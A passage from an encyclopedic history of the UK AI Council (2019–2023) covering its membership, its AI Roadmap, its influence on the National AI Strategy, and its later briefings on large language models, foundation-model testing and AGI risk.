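# The UK AI Council, 2019–2023

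## How the Council was set up, who sat on it and how it worked

The AI Council was a committee of independent experts that advised the UK government on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2019 to 2023. According to the UK government's *AI Council* page, its remit was to advise ministers and officials and to provide "high-level leadership" of the AI ecosystem, the Council's term for the companies, researchers, investors, charities and public bodies working on AI in the UK. Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur, chaired the Council, and around twenty volunteers from companies, universities and public bodies sat on it. Its best-known publication, the AI Roadmap of January 2021, made 16 recommendations to government. The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023.

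### From a review to a first meeting

The idea for the AI Council came from a review that the government commissioned from Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then head of BenevolentTech. They published *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* in October 2017. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists 18 recommendations on data, skills, research and the uptake of AI. One was for a UK AI Council to "help coordinate and grow AI in the UK". Hall and Pesenti put it under uptake, near export support and practical guidance for businesses, which suggests that they were thinking more about industrial growth than regulation.

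Ministers took up the proposal in April 2018 in the UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, an agreement with industry and universities worth up to £0.95 billion, of which up to £603 million was new money. They described a stronger Council than the one that eventually met. It would have "ministerial representation" and oversee the deal's implementation, and a new government unit, the Office for AI, would report to it regularly. But the document also says the Office for AI would lead the oversight, which left the two bodies' responsibilities unclear.

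The government had planned the Council's first meeting for the second quarter of 2018, but by June it had appointed only a chair. Matt Hancock, the digital secretary, named Goldstaub to lead "a new industry body" in the government's announcement *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*. His successor, Jeremy Wright, announced the 21 other members almost a year later, on 16 May 2019. The Council first met on 9 September 2019 at Church House in Westminster, more than fourteen months later than planned.

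In November 2018 ministers still described the Council as overseeing the Sector Deal, but the terms of reference it approved at its first meeting no longer included this job. They covered only advice, discussion, sharing expertise, horizon-scanning (looking out for new technologies and their effects) and work on public perception.

### What the terms of reference allowed

The Council was non-statutory, meaning that no Act of Parliament established it. Ministers created it by decision and could end it the same way. It could not demand documents, make rules, fine companies or block policies, which regulators with legal powers can sometimes do.

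At that first meeting members approved two papers: the "Framework", which is the AI Council's terms of reference, and "Ways of Working", which covers the secretariat's role and dealings with officials. The one real obligation the Framework placed on government departments was to answer any Council recommendation at the following meeting. Ministers from the two sponsoring departments (business, and digital and culture) were to attend at least once a year, and the chair was to meet both secretaries of state annually. The Council agreed its own priorities each year and could form working groups that included outsiders.

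The Council's members were independent, but civil servants in the Office for AI arranged the meetings, wrote the minutes and advised on the priorities. Working groups had to keep the Office informed of their likely findings during a project, and members could not disclose papers until the secretariat released them. This gave officials time to prepare a useful reply, but it also meant that any sharp criticism would normally reach the government well before it reached the public.

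The secretaries of state invited the chair without an open competition, and then invited the members jointly with her in the same way. Terms lasted up to three years, with a presumption against serving more than two terms. The UK government cited the three-year limit when it closed the Council, by which time most members had served about four years. Members gave roughly two days a quarter, could not send deputies, and had to attend most meetings.

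### The members

The minutes of the Council's first meeting list 22 members, 16 of whom were present (AI Council, 2019). The final list has 19. The table groups the members by their affiliations in the 2019 minutes, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Background | Members in September 2019 | Changes by the final list |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | Tabitha Goldstaub (CogX), Alice Bentinck (Entrepreneur First), Chris Bishop (Microsoft Research), Ann Cairns (Mastercard), Paul Clarke (Ocado), Priya Lakhani (CENTURY Tech), Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind), Marc Warner (Faculty) | Bentinck, Bishop and Suleyman left; Lila Ibrahim (DeepMind) and Adrian Joseph (BT) joined |
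| Universities | Pete Burnap (Cardiff), Claire Craig (Queen's College, Oxford), Wendy Hall (Southampton), Nick Jennings (Imperial), David Lane (Edinburgh Centre for Robotics), Neil Lawrence (Sheffield), Máire O'Neill (Queen's Belfast) | None |
| Public bodies and national institutes | Rachel Dunscombe (NHS Digital Academy), Patricia Hodgson (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation), Adrian Smith (Alan Turing Institute), Mark Walport (UK Research and Innovation), Alice Webb (BBC) | Webb left |
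| Charity and philanthropy | Kriti Sharma (AI for Good), Martin Tisné (Luminate) | Sharma left |

Sharma stepped down "by mutual consent" because of other commitments, according to the March 2021 minutes (AI Council, 2021). The same minutes record that Ibrahim and Joseph were welcomed, and no longer list Webb or Suleyman. Bentinck left sometime after that meeting. Bishop was still a member in April 2022, when the AI Council (2022) recorded his apologies for absence.

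Several members came from companies that built or sold AI and had a direct stake in the policy. DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was the country's leading AI laboratory. Microsoft had a large research laboratory in Cambridge. Faculty was a London consultancy that sold AI services, and the government was already one of its clients. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2019) progress report notes that the government had worked with the firm on a review of AI in the public sector. Lakhani had founded CENTURY Tech, an AI platform for education, and the government described Goldstaub's firm, CognitionX, as an AI company. The Council's minutes give only Lawrence's university, but the UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council to supercharge the UK’s artificial intelligence* says he was also a director of machine learning at Amazon.

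As a safeguard, members had to sit in a personal capacity and not as representatives of their employers. They also agreed not to use the Council to promote their own interests or those of connected firms. Ministers appear to have taken the personal-capacity rule seriously, because five members kept their seats after changing roles. Clarke left Ocado, Walport left UK Research and Innovation, Hodgson left the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and Jennings and Lawrence changed universities. DeepMind looks like an exception, since one of its executives followed another, but that single case could be chance, and nobody from Microsoft replaced Bishop.

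It is much harder to tell whether the company members steered the advice. The published summaries attribute remarks only when a conflict of interest needs recording, and the minutes of the first three meetings record none. Suleyman and Bishop sent apologies to all three meetings, and Warner to two, so for at least the first six months DeepMind, Microsoft and Faculty had less say in the meetings than the membership list suggests.

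### Goldstaub as chair

Goldstaub had co-founded the online video distributor Rightster and then CognitionX, a platform that gave businesses information about AI and access to experts. She ran CogX, one of the world's largest gatherings of AI specialists. The Bennett School's *Tabitha Goldstaub* profile also lists a book for general readers, *How To Talk To Robots*.

Goldstaub was also the government's AI Business Champion. AI and data made up one of four "Grand Challenges" in the industrial strategy of the time, and the champion's task was to engage companies and raise the challenge's profile. Hall was the matching Skills Champion. Goldstaub was therefore a public advocate for the use of AI in business while chairing the government's advisory committee. She described her cause as "rapid and responsible adoption". The two posts fitted together well enough if the Council's purpose was growth,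 but less well if it might have to advise going slower. She also had considerable influence over the Council's character, since she helped to choose its members, oversaw its work and was its main spokesperson.

### The neighbouring bodies

The Council worked alongside three other organisations concerned with AI. The Office for AI, a joint unit of the two sponsoring departments, made and carried out policy and served as the Council's secretariat. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised on ethics and governance. According to the UK government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*, the CDEI was to look for gaps in the rules and recommend regulatory action, and its first projects covered how people are targeted online and bias in algorithms. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, did research with a network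 of universities. That left the Council with AI adoption, skills, access to data and the general direction of policy.

In practice, the Council's work overlapped with that of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). When the UK government announced the Council's members, it listed "data & ethics" first among the topics for the Council's wider circle of experts, although the CDEI had already been working on that subject for six months. At their first meeting, members agreed that the Council should look to work with the CDEI when promoting AI ethics to the public.

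Some people also held roles in more than one of these bodies. Hodgson and Sharma sat on both the Council and the CDEI's board. Smith ran the Turing Institute, where two other members of the CDEI board, Luciano Floridi and Adrian Weller, held posts. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, advised the Office for AI while his co-founder Suleyman sat on the Council. The CDEI board included Richard Sargeant of ASI Data Science, the company that became Faculty. These overlaps must have made coordination easier, but they also mean that agreement between the bodies counts for less than it would have from separate groups.

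### One working cycle, and its interruption

Members discussed possible themes in individual meetings over the summer of 2019, and in September the Council settled on three: data, skills, and "narrative and perception", meaning how the public hears and thinks about AI. Health was to be the common aim of all three because of "a significant pull from Government", according to the minutes. Lawrence and Tisné led a working group on data, and Hall led one on skills. The third theme was partly promotional. Members wanted to move public discussion away from the extremes towards a more balanced account of what AI can and cannot do, while the UK government described the aim as "tackling negative perceptions" to raise confidence in the technology.

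The Council then invited outsiders to contribute, and more than 500 people and organisations responded, according to the minutes of its December meeting (AI Council, 2019). The meeting fell just before a general election, so officials could only listen and take notes, and members used the time to plan. The data group wanted to map the barriers to data sharing in each sector. The skills group, which had added diversity to its title, discussed online learning, teacher training and whether the apprenticeship levy, a charge on large employers that funds training, could cover AI skills. The narratives group decided that most stories about AI already existed and that who told them mattered just as much.

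By March 2020 the results were modest. The AI Council (2020) minutes describe a survey of data-sharing examples, run with the Open Data Institute, a London non-profit, and civil servants working on the National Data Strategy. The first responses "largely reflected existing research", so the group planned to send the survey to more people. The skills group was about to ask its contributors for ideas on diversity. The narratives group was still refining its questionnaire, and the BBC had offered to sort the answers. The volunteers gave only two days a quarter, and an election had taken up part of the previous six months.

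At the end of March the Council paused all three groups because of the pandemic and began weekly crisis meetings. These became fortnightly from 7 May, and the Council returned to quarterly meetings on 1 June. The AI Council's *Covid-19* note lists subjects including finance for AI start-ups, the effect on research and development, and the use of "digital twins", computer models of real systems, to help manage complex operations. Members also told one another about their own work on the pandemic and looked for ways to collaborate. The note is a list of activities, and it is difficult to tell from it whether they changed any particular decision.

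The Council said it meant to restart the working groups when it could, perhaps with different priorities. But its next project was a joint effort by the whole membership. According to the timeline in its *AI Roadmap* (2021) slides, the Council began work in June 2020 on a collective vision for AI in the UK, which grew into the Roadmap.

### The report on data stewardship

Work on data sharing did lead to one substantial publication, through a group separate from the Council's own data group. The Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute jointly published *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* in March 2021. The institute is an independent research body, funded by the Nuffield Foundation, that studies the effects of data and AI on society. Hall had set up the separate group of 18 lawyers, technologists and policy specialists, which first met in December 2019. The Royal Society, the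 national academy of science, supported the group until August 2020, when the institute took over. Its members included Lawrence and Tisné, who led the Council's data group. Hall sat on the Council and also chaired the institute.

The 2017 review's first recommendation was a programme to develop "data trusts", a phrase Hall and Pesenti used loosely for any trustworthy arrangement by which organisations share data. The Open Data Institute then explored the idea in three government-backed pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich, but these covered only the early stages of scoping and design. Meanwhile, some lawyers had begun to take the word "trust" literally and ask what trust law could do. In her foreword, Hall cites the controversy over a Google affiliate's plans for Toronto's waterfront as a warning that calling something a trust does not make it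 trustworthy.

Her group compared three legal forms, mainly for personal data and under UK law:

- In a data trust, people hand their data rights, or the benefit of those rights, to a trustee. The trustee has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in their interest, and a court can step in if the trustee fails. This suits people who want someone to negotiate for them with the companies that use their data.
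- In a data cooperative, members pool their data and run the organisation themselves, each with an equal stake. The difficulty is that those in charge may have to serve every member's interests at once, or get everyone to agree.
- Under a corporate or contractual arrangement, organisations share data on agreed terms, and an independent steward grants access and enforces the rules. This is the natural choice for companies that see a benefit in sharing but do not know one another well enough to do it unaided.

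The group recommended no single form, because the choice depends on the purpose and on who is taking part. Cooperatives and contractual arrangements already existed, but data trusts in the strict legal sense still needed testing, more than three years after the review had brought the term into government policy. The report is more practical for a lawyer or official choosing between the three than anything the Council's own working groups had produced before the pause. It is less clear how much credit belongs to the Council, which lent its name to the report and supplied three of the 18 authors. Hall placed the work under the Roadmap's recommendation that the UK should lead in developing ways to govern data.

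## The AI Roadmap and what the government took from it

When the AI Council met online on 11 June 2020, officials asked it to consider a research and development strategy, a House of Commons inquiry into a proposed agency for high-risk research, and the recovery from the pandemic. Members kept returning to the problem that they had no agreed view on which to base a response. According to the Council's minutes, they left the Commons inquiry to individual members and put their joint effort into a "vision" for AI, with a "Roadmap" setting out what it would take to achieve it. Officials mentioned the government's priorities at the time, including jobs, growth and "levelling up" (reducing regional inequality), all of which appear throughout the finished report.

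Accounts differ slightly on whose idea the roadmap was. Hall wrote in a 2022 article, *Embedding AI everywhere and at every level*, that the Council "was asked" to produce a roadmap for the following five years. According to the minutes, members arrived at the plan themselves, though someone in government may well have suggested it privately.

In September, AI Council members discussed how the Roadmap could have the most effect, and the minutes include a suggestion to concentrate on areas with less government support. The final text mostly does the opposite, since its premise is that the UK should "double down" on the best of its existing investments. The Council also held more than 50 meetings with people working in AI. According to the December minutes, the Roadmap was already influencing government policy a month before it was published.

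The Council published the Roadmap on 6 January 2021. More than 100 outside experts contributed, and the Council named 32 of them, including Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Ottoline Leyser, head of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Several contributors ran organisations whose work the Council praised or wanted to expand, such as Tech Nation and the National Centre for Computing Education. The Council also asked for long-term public funding for the Alan Turing Institute, which Smith ran, though he sent apologies for the June, September and December meetings. The contributors knew the field well, but the Roadmap is closer to a statement of what the AI sector wanted than to an outside assessment.

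### The four pillars

The Council mainly asked the government to write a National AI Strategy and scale up investment for at least a decade. It offered 16 recommendations to inform that strategy, grouped under four "pillars".

| Pillar | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Research, development and innovation | 1. Increase public investment and attract talent<br>2. Make the Alan Turing Institute truly national, with secure funding<br>3. Use AI in "moonshots", which are ambitious, high-risk research programmes |
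| Skills and diversity | 4. Commit to ten years of high-level training<br>5. Make diversity and inclusion a priority<br>6. Achieve AI and data literacy for everyone |
| Data, infrastructure and public trust | 7. Improve access to data<br>8. Lead in developing ways to govern data<br>9. Build trust through public scrutiny<br>10. Position the UK among the major AI nations |
| National, cross-sector adoption | 11. Raise buyers' confidence and ability to use AI<br>12. Support AI start-ups<br>13. Help the public sector invest well in AI<br>14. Use AI to reach net zero carbon emissions<br>15. Use AI in defence and security<br>16. Use AI in healthcare |

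Some of the Roadmap's recommendations are so broad that hardly any government would object to them. The Council anticipated this criticism and argued that recommendations that might look like truisms would require difficult, sustained change. It cited Germany's commitment of €3.1 billion up to 2025 and France's €1.5 billion up to 2022, but did not estimate the cost of its own proposals. It also left the government to decide which proposals should come first.

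The Council thought the Turing Institute's original membership model had unintentionally shut out excellent research teams in parts of the UK. It wanted the institute to become the headquarters of a network of centres, physical or virtual, that would do research, help local organisations use AI and retrain workers. It saw the National Cyber Security Centre as one possible model. It also thought assured public funding would let the institute plan ahead and take on long-term problems, such as developing AI systems whose decisions people can understand ("explainable AI").

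The boldest proposal was a Public Interest Data Bill. The Council argued that technology companies draw value from data about whole groups of people, while the law mainly protects individuals, for example by asking for their consent. A person can therefore agree to share data about themselves and have no say when a company or public body uses the combined data of thousands of people to make decisions about a neighbourhood. The Bill would have had three elements:

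- clear transparency about automated decision-making, including the purpose of an algorithm and the data used to train it;
- a right for the public to give meaningful input, for instance when an organisation assesses an algorithm's likely effects;
- the ability to enforce sanctions.

The Council offered the Bill only as an example of how to achieve the ninth of its 16 recommendations, on public scrutiny. It said the three elements "could" go into such a law, but did not say who would impose the sanctions or how large they might be. That made it easy for the government to accept the recommendation and ignore the Bill.

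### Skills and diversity

The ten-year training programme would cover research fellowships, PhDs across many disciplines, industry-led master's degrees and master's-level apprenticeships (level 7). The Council believed unmet demand justified five to ten times as many places as in the 2017 review, but it did not show how it reached that figure.

The Council wanted every child to leave school with a basic sense of how AI works. This meant knowing some of the technical basics, what questions to ask about an AI product and what risks to look out for. AI would eventually be taught both as a specialist subject and within others, such as citizenship, geography and history. Since that might take a decade, the Council suggested that the National Centre for Computing Education write materials for every stage of school in the meantime. All teachers would complete training by a set deadline.

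The Council proposed an online academy for adults, starting with accredited introductory courses. The academy would also hold resources for teachers and support local discussions about new uses of AI. To encourage employers to pay for retraining, the Council proposed extending the tax relief businesses received for research and development.

The Council wanted the government to measure the lack of diversity in AI before deciding where to spend. It recommended "forensically tracking" who worked in the field, as the National Cyber Security Centre had recently done for cyber security. It argued that a more diverse workforce would ask different research questions and build technology that served more people.

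The government had already funded postgraduate conversion courses, which let graduates of other subjects move into AI and data science, and their diversity figures were encouraging. Of the students with scholarships, 76% were women, 45% were Black and 24% were disabled, according to the AI Council's December 2020 minutes. But the scholarships were aimed at under-represented people and went to only a minority of students. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) reports over 1,200 students enrolling in the first year, with 22% on scholarships, or roughly 260 people. Among all the students, just over 40% were women, a quarter were Black and 15% were disabled. The courses were still far more diverse than the industry. In research for the Office for AI, 53% of firms said none of their AI employees were women.

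In October 2021, after the Roadmap, the chancellor announced 2,000 more scholarships under this scheme, the University of Birmingham reported. Hall considered the effect on diversity the most important feature of the funding. Tracking of diversity was much less thorough than the Council had wanted. Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), written for the government, includes a chapter on workforce diversity and builds on a study from 2020. Two studies five years apart can show a trend but are little help in deciding where to invest each year.

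According to the AI Council's minutes, members returned to the subject of skills in September 2022 and agreed to set up a sub-committee on it. This was 20 months after the Roadmap and nine months before the Council's last meeting, so the sub-committee had little time to do its work.

### Reactions to the Roadmap

Published reactions were mostly favourable. The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *AI Council AI Roadmap* (2021) described the proposals as "deeply ambitious and innovative". *AI Update The Future of AI Policy in the UK*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, gave the Public Interest Data Bill more prominence than the Council had. BCS's *National AI Strategy* urged the government to take account of the Roadmap, but BCS is the professional body for computing, and its director of education had contributed to the Roadmap.

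Support from law firms and professional bodies is fairly weak evidence of the Roadmap's quality, because they often benefit from more policy activity in their fields. Outright criticism is hard to find, perhaps because few people outside the AI sector were paying attention. The most obvious objection is that a government could accept nearly all 16 recommendations without committing to a specific amount of money or a date.

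### The round tables and the survey

By May 2021 the government had promised a National AI Strategy, and the Council was helping the Office for AI gather evidence for it. Members led a series of round tables that spring, according to the Council's minutes, and later held one with the Welsh AI community. They also planned a survey of the AI ecosystem, which the Turing Institute hosted and analysed.

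The AI ecosystem survey had the same four themes as the Roadmap, according to the OECD's 2025 entry for the *AI Ecosystem Survey Summary Report*. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, included some of the survey's questions in its reply, *AI Strategy Survey* (2021). These questions asked what helps businesses get value from AI, how organisations can build trust and transparency, and what most increases buyers' confidence. A final question invited any other message for the team writing the strategy.

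More than 400 responses came in. Faculty's *The UK has the chance to be a world leader* (2021), a column by Council member Marc Warner, gives the main results:

- **Research:** Only about a third thought the UK was investing enough in using AI across research. About three quarters saw bottlenecks that public investment in talent could ease.
- **Skills:** 81% saw barriers to recruiting and keeping top AI talent. Only about a fifth thought businesses knew enough to see where AI could be valuable.
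- **Data and trust:** 88% wanted the UK to lead in developing data governance. More than three quarters considered increased regulation a priority for public trust.
- **Adoption:** 70% thought national adoption depended on government initiatives and investment. Only around half thought changes in the law would encourage adoption in their own sector.

These percentages describe only the people who chose to reply and do not represent British businesses or the public. techUK's *AI Council's National AI Strategy Ecosystem Survey* (2021), a notice from the technology trade association, invited anyone researching, developing, working with or using AI to take part by 20 June. Respondents could skip questions. People with a stake in AI were likely to favour more spending on it, and some of the survey's statements closely followed the Roadmap's recommendations. The survey was therefore a useful check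 on whether the Council's own community agreed with it, but not an independent test of the advice.

The result on regulation went against what many respondents might have wanted for their businesses. Not everyone agreed with it. ICAEW saw no evidence that professional services needed new rules specifically for AI, and Warner argued against treating AI as a single technology, preferring rules that varied with its use.

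The Council and the Turing published the summary in the week of 6 September 2021, about two weeks before the strategy. According to the Council's minutes, officials came to its meeting on 9 September with the strategy's three pillars and a list of actions already prepared. They thanked members for the Roadmap and the survey. The summary came out too late for much public debate about what the strategy should take from it. Ministers used three of the survey's results in the final text. Two were about shortages of skills and training, and the third was that 72% wanted the government to increase buyers' confidence and ability to use AI. Ministers left out the result that a majority wanted more regulation.

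### What reached the National AI Strategy

The government published its ten-year strategy on 22 September 2021. Its three pillars were investment in the AI ecosystem, the spread of AI to all sectors and regions, and governance. The table compares the strategy with five of the Council's proposals. The first was the Council's central request and the last was its most distinctive idea, although neither was among the numbered recommendations.

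| The Council's proposal | In the strategy | Later delivery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A National AI Strategy | A ten-year plan, with no new investment announced | Extra scholarships and research awards from October 2021 | Adopted |
| A national Turing Institute with secure long-term funding | The Turing as the hub of a national network, without a long-term funding guarantee | UKRI funding for the Turing to help connect the AI ecosystem | Diluted |
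| Ten years of training, with five to ten times as many places | Continued support for existing schemes | 2,000 more scholarships | Diluted |
| More confidence and ability to use AI among businesses | A programme for promising sectors that made little use of AI | BridgeAI, a programme for four such industries | Adopted |
| A Public Interest Data Bill | No bill, but work on a transparency standard for public-sector algorithms | No such bill followed | Dropped |

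The government's AI strategy is the Council's best claim to influence. Ministers credited the Council with a "central role" in gathering evidence, and the government committed to a strategy within months of the Roadmap. It might have written one anyway, since the 2018 Sector Deal commitments were ending and other countries already had national plans. The Council probably brought the decision forward and gave officials a structure to start from.

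It is harder to credit the Council with the Turing's new role, because UKRI's *Transforming Our World With AI* (2021), published a month after the Roadmap, also proposed a national network around a central organisation that would build on the Turing's success. The AI Council's minutes show that the two bodies had worked to align their messages by September 2020, so the proposals were similar more because the bodies coordinated than because one persuaded the other. A year after the strategy, a UKRI official told members about funding for the Turing to connect researchers, innovators and practitioners. This met part of the Council's request but fell well short of the long-term security it thought the institute needed.

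The training programme also built on conversion courses, doctoral centres and Turing fellowships that all predated the Roadmap. The new scholarships expanded only one scheme, and the strategy did not include a ten-year commitment, the larger increase in places or the online academy. For schools, ministers promised to keep supporting the National Centre for Computing Education and to improve careers guidance, which fell well short of AI literacy for every child.

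Business adoption went better. In the strategy, the government announced a joint programme by the Office for AI and UKRI for sectors with high potential but low use of AI. Innovate UK Business Connect (2024) says BridgeAI encourages adoption in four such industries and supports the strategy's aims. The Council had asked for action across all sectors and company sizes, so it was the government that chose where to begin.

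Only one of the Bill's three elements, transparency, made much progress. Officials were developing a standard for how public bodies disclose their use of algorithms, and the Council advised them. But the government had committed to this in its National Data Strategy of September 2020, before the Roadmap came out. The AI strategy included no equivalent actions for public input or sanctions, which would have given people some power over the decisions. The Council had also suggested that an independent body recommend the next steps in AI governance. Ministers instead asked the Office for AI to develop a national position, with a white paper due in early 2022.

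Smaller traces of the Roadmap appear elsewhere. Ministers cited its warning that a shortage of later-stage funding made it hard for AI companies to grow under British ownership, and promised to report on investment gaps by autumn 2022. They also planned to consult on digital twins and "living labs" (places for testing technology in realistic conditions), both of which the Council had promoted. In health and defence, by contrast, the Council was mostly endorsing work already under way. The strategy also went beyond the Roadmap in places, most notably in its passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

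Ministers promised to "renew and strengthen" the Council's role and expected it to help hold the government to account for the actions in the strategy. In September 2022 members agreed to write a note on where the government should focus over the coming year, but the UK government's page for the Council does not list such a note among the Council's reports.

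## What the Council said about large language models and AGI risk

### Safety in the Roadmap

In the Roadmap, the Council treated safety mainly as a requirement for public trust, which AI would need to be used more widely. One of its suggested moonshots was a research programme on "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI", and it expected such methods to speed up the use of AI across many sectors. It warned that automating public services put the rights of the poorest people at particular risk, and it wanted independent ethics committees to consider the effects. It also wanted developers to test systems in digital twins and living labs before releasing them.

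The Roadmap does not mention AGI or the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system. The Council advised planning for "the next 10-50 years", but it did not say what AI might be able to do by then. In the passage on schools, the Council thought that people without a basic understanding of AI would be equally vulnerable to "misplaced fear" and "over-persuasive hype". That passage is not about catastrophic risk, so it is poor evidence that members dismissed such risk.

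The Council's members knew people who took AGI risk seriously. Contributors to the Council's Roadmap included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how to keep control of machines more capable than people. It is unknown whether either man raised the subject with the Council.

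The Roadmap also has nothing specific on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. The Council recognised that recent progress had come from increasing data and computing power a million-fold or more. But for future research, it favoured learning from small data sets and hoped the UK could "leap-frog" existing machine learning. LLMs went on to improve mostly through more data and computing power. Because the Council had been asked to look out for new technologies, missing LLMs was arguably a worse failure than leaving out AGI.

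### AGI in the National AI Strategy

Eight months later, ministers went much further. In the National AI Strategy, the UK government said that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". "Non-aligned" here means that the system's goals do not match what people want. Ministers still put the effects of existing systems first, and the same passage covers deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure. They promised four main things:

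- The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise.
- The government would monitor progress in AI more precisely and more quickly.
- Officials would work with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.
- Central government would consider both narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue".

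None of these came with a budget or a deadline, and ministers did not say how to judge whether officials had assessed the risks well.

It is not clear who persuaded the government to include the passage. Ministers credited the Council with a "key role" in reaching the strategy and informing its direction, but they were referring to the whole document. The Council had published nothing on AGI, and officials already had a list of actions when they met members two weeks before publication.

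Some people in the effective altruism movement credit *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), with influencing the strategy. *Angus Mercer*, a profile of CLTR's chief executive on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes CLTR as a non-profit that connects policymakers with academics working on long-term challenges, so influencing a document like this fits its purpose. But the claim rests on the similarity between the report's concerns and the strategy's, and no public record of the drafting confirms it. The strategy's notes also cite *Human Compatible* and a 2016 magazine article on existential risk from AI, so the drafters had other sources. CLTR may well have helped, but there is less reason to think the Council did.

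### The memo of December 2022

The Council met in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and discussed regulation, skills and research funding. The minutes (AI Council, 2022) mention neither LLMs nor AGI. By December, members had drafted a memo urging the government to act quickly on LLMs. The memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (AI Council, 2022), gives GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, as its example of recent success and does not mention ChatGPT, so members may have begun work on it before the chatbot became famous.

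The memo is mainly an argument for sovereign capability, the ability to build and run a technology domestically without depending on foreign companies. American and Chinese firms led the field, and the Council expected the gap to widen. British start-ups lacked the long-term capital available in the United States, and academics lacked the computing power of the technology giants. Other AI methods benefited from spreading expertise around the country, but LLMs needed a "critical mass" of money and people in one effort. The Council did not think open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, would solve the problem, because it expected them to develop much more slowly than the best private systems.

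It also saw large benefits for public services. LLMs could tutor pupils, summarise patients' records for doctors and help citizens find information scattered across government websites. The government could encourage British suppliers by becoming an early customer.

Careless design or use of LLMs could lead to biased or abusive output, false information, and users mistaking a machine for a person. LLMs could also be used to cause harm deliberately. The Council thought hostile states were probably already using them to spread disinformation, talk to British and allied personnel in chat rooms and deliver malicious software. It warned that within two to five years attackers might use LLMs to find weaknesses in computer code and exploit them in real time, or to identify undercover agents. The Council cited these threats as another reason to build a national model, which could also help with defence.

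That last step needed more argument. A country may need its own model for secret work, or in case a foreign supplier cuts off access, but owning one would not necessarily do much to stop disinformation or fraud carried out with someone else's model. The Council did not separate the tasks that required British ownership from those for which a reliable contract with a foreign company would be enough.

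The Council made a cautious formal recommendation that the government work with industry and academia to examine the options, understand "the risks of doing nothing" and write a plan of action. It gave no cost estimate and did not say who should build the model. It proposed discussing regulation with allies, but not testing models for dangerous abilities before release. It expected performance to improve significantly in the coming years, yet it did not discuss AGI, loss of control, or whether the UK might add to the danger by joining the race.

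The Council also had a potential conflict of interest. It wanted public-sector programmes developed with "British founded, headquartered and owned applied AI specialist companies". Faculty, Marc Warner's consultancy, was an obvious candidate for this work. The memo does not name its authors or mention members' interests. The argument for British suppliers may still have been right, but ministers needed to know who stood to gain from it.

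The public copy is marked as a draft, but the Council almost certainly sent some version to the government. The machine learning group at Cambridge, where Neil Lawrence works, lists it as a letter to the science minister, and the Council later called it a "ministerial briefing". The final wording could differ from the draft.

### What members told Parliament

Adrian Joseph made the memo's argument public on 22 February 2023, when he appeared before MPs as BT's chief data and AI officer, beside witnesses from Google and Microsoft. He also spoke about his work on the Council, which he said had "written to the Government" to recommend national investment in LLMs (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He agreed with the chair that an AI "arms race" was under way, and said it had been going on for ten or even twenty years. He thought that without investment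 the UK could fall behind the large technology companies and possibly China, with risks for cyber security and healthcare.

When an MP asked about the dangers of AI, Joseph named privacy, bias, ethics and "uncontrolled automation". He explained the last as a reason to keep "a human in the loop", and said that a person working with an algorithm always outperformed either alone. He was talking about supervising automated decisions, and did not discuss machines that might resist supervision.

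Wendy Hall gave evidence later the same morning. Tech Monitor reported that she supported a sovereign LLM, particularly for use with NHS data, and asked whether the country wanted to rely on foreign technology for something so powerful. She wanted the government to act as a facilitator and thought the money was already "out there", which was more optimistic than the memo's complaint about the shortage of long-term capital. She also said the UK needed to keep its "foot on the accelerator".

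### A proving ground for models

By April the Council's position had developed. Lawrence led a subgroup with Tabitha Goldstaub, Hall, Nick Jennings and Warner, which consulted people in research, industry, government and civil society. Its briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (AI Council, 2023), covers foundation models, a class of AI systems that includes large language models. Developers train these systems on very large data sets and can adapt them to many tasks. The government had just announced a taskforce on foundation models, and the subgroup hoped to influence its scope.

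The most original idea was a "proving ground" for testing models. The subgroup took it from the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, founded in 1915, a forerunner of NASA. By the Second World War, the committee was using wind tunnels and test pilots to test each new aircraft before deployment. It left building aircraft to others, and its engineers studied problems that appeared in use. The subgroup wanted a well-funded British centre to do the same for AI, with researchers working alongside engineers from companies and government.

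This was closer to a safety policy than anything in the December memo. The subgroup listed testing the abilities and limits of models first among seven functions that the UK needed. It also put less weight on ownership, accepting that the country could own some capabilities, get access to others through companies and develop others with allies. But the subgroup described the centre mainly as a way to get useful systems working on national priorities. It did not say what the centre should do if a model failed a test, or whether anyone would have the power to stop the model's release.

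The closest the briefing comes to discussing AGI is a warning that the government should be ready for "rapid discontinuities in AI capabilities". The subgroup also wrote that foundation models "do not display the type of intelligence expected from humans". The Council met later that month without Lawrence. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2023), members supported the new taskforce and discussed regulation. The minutes do not mention AGI.

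### Marc Warner and the ban that the Council did not consider

In June, Warner went much further, saying in the BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns* that governments might eventually have to ban some AGI systems. He had also signed a public statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, warning that AI could lead to human extinction.

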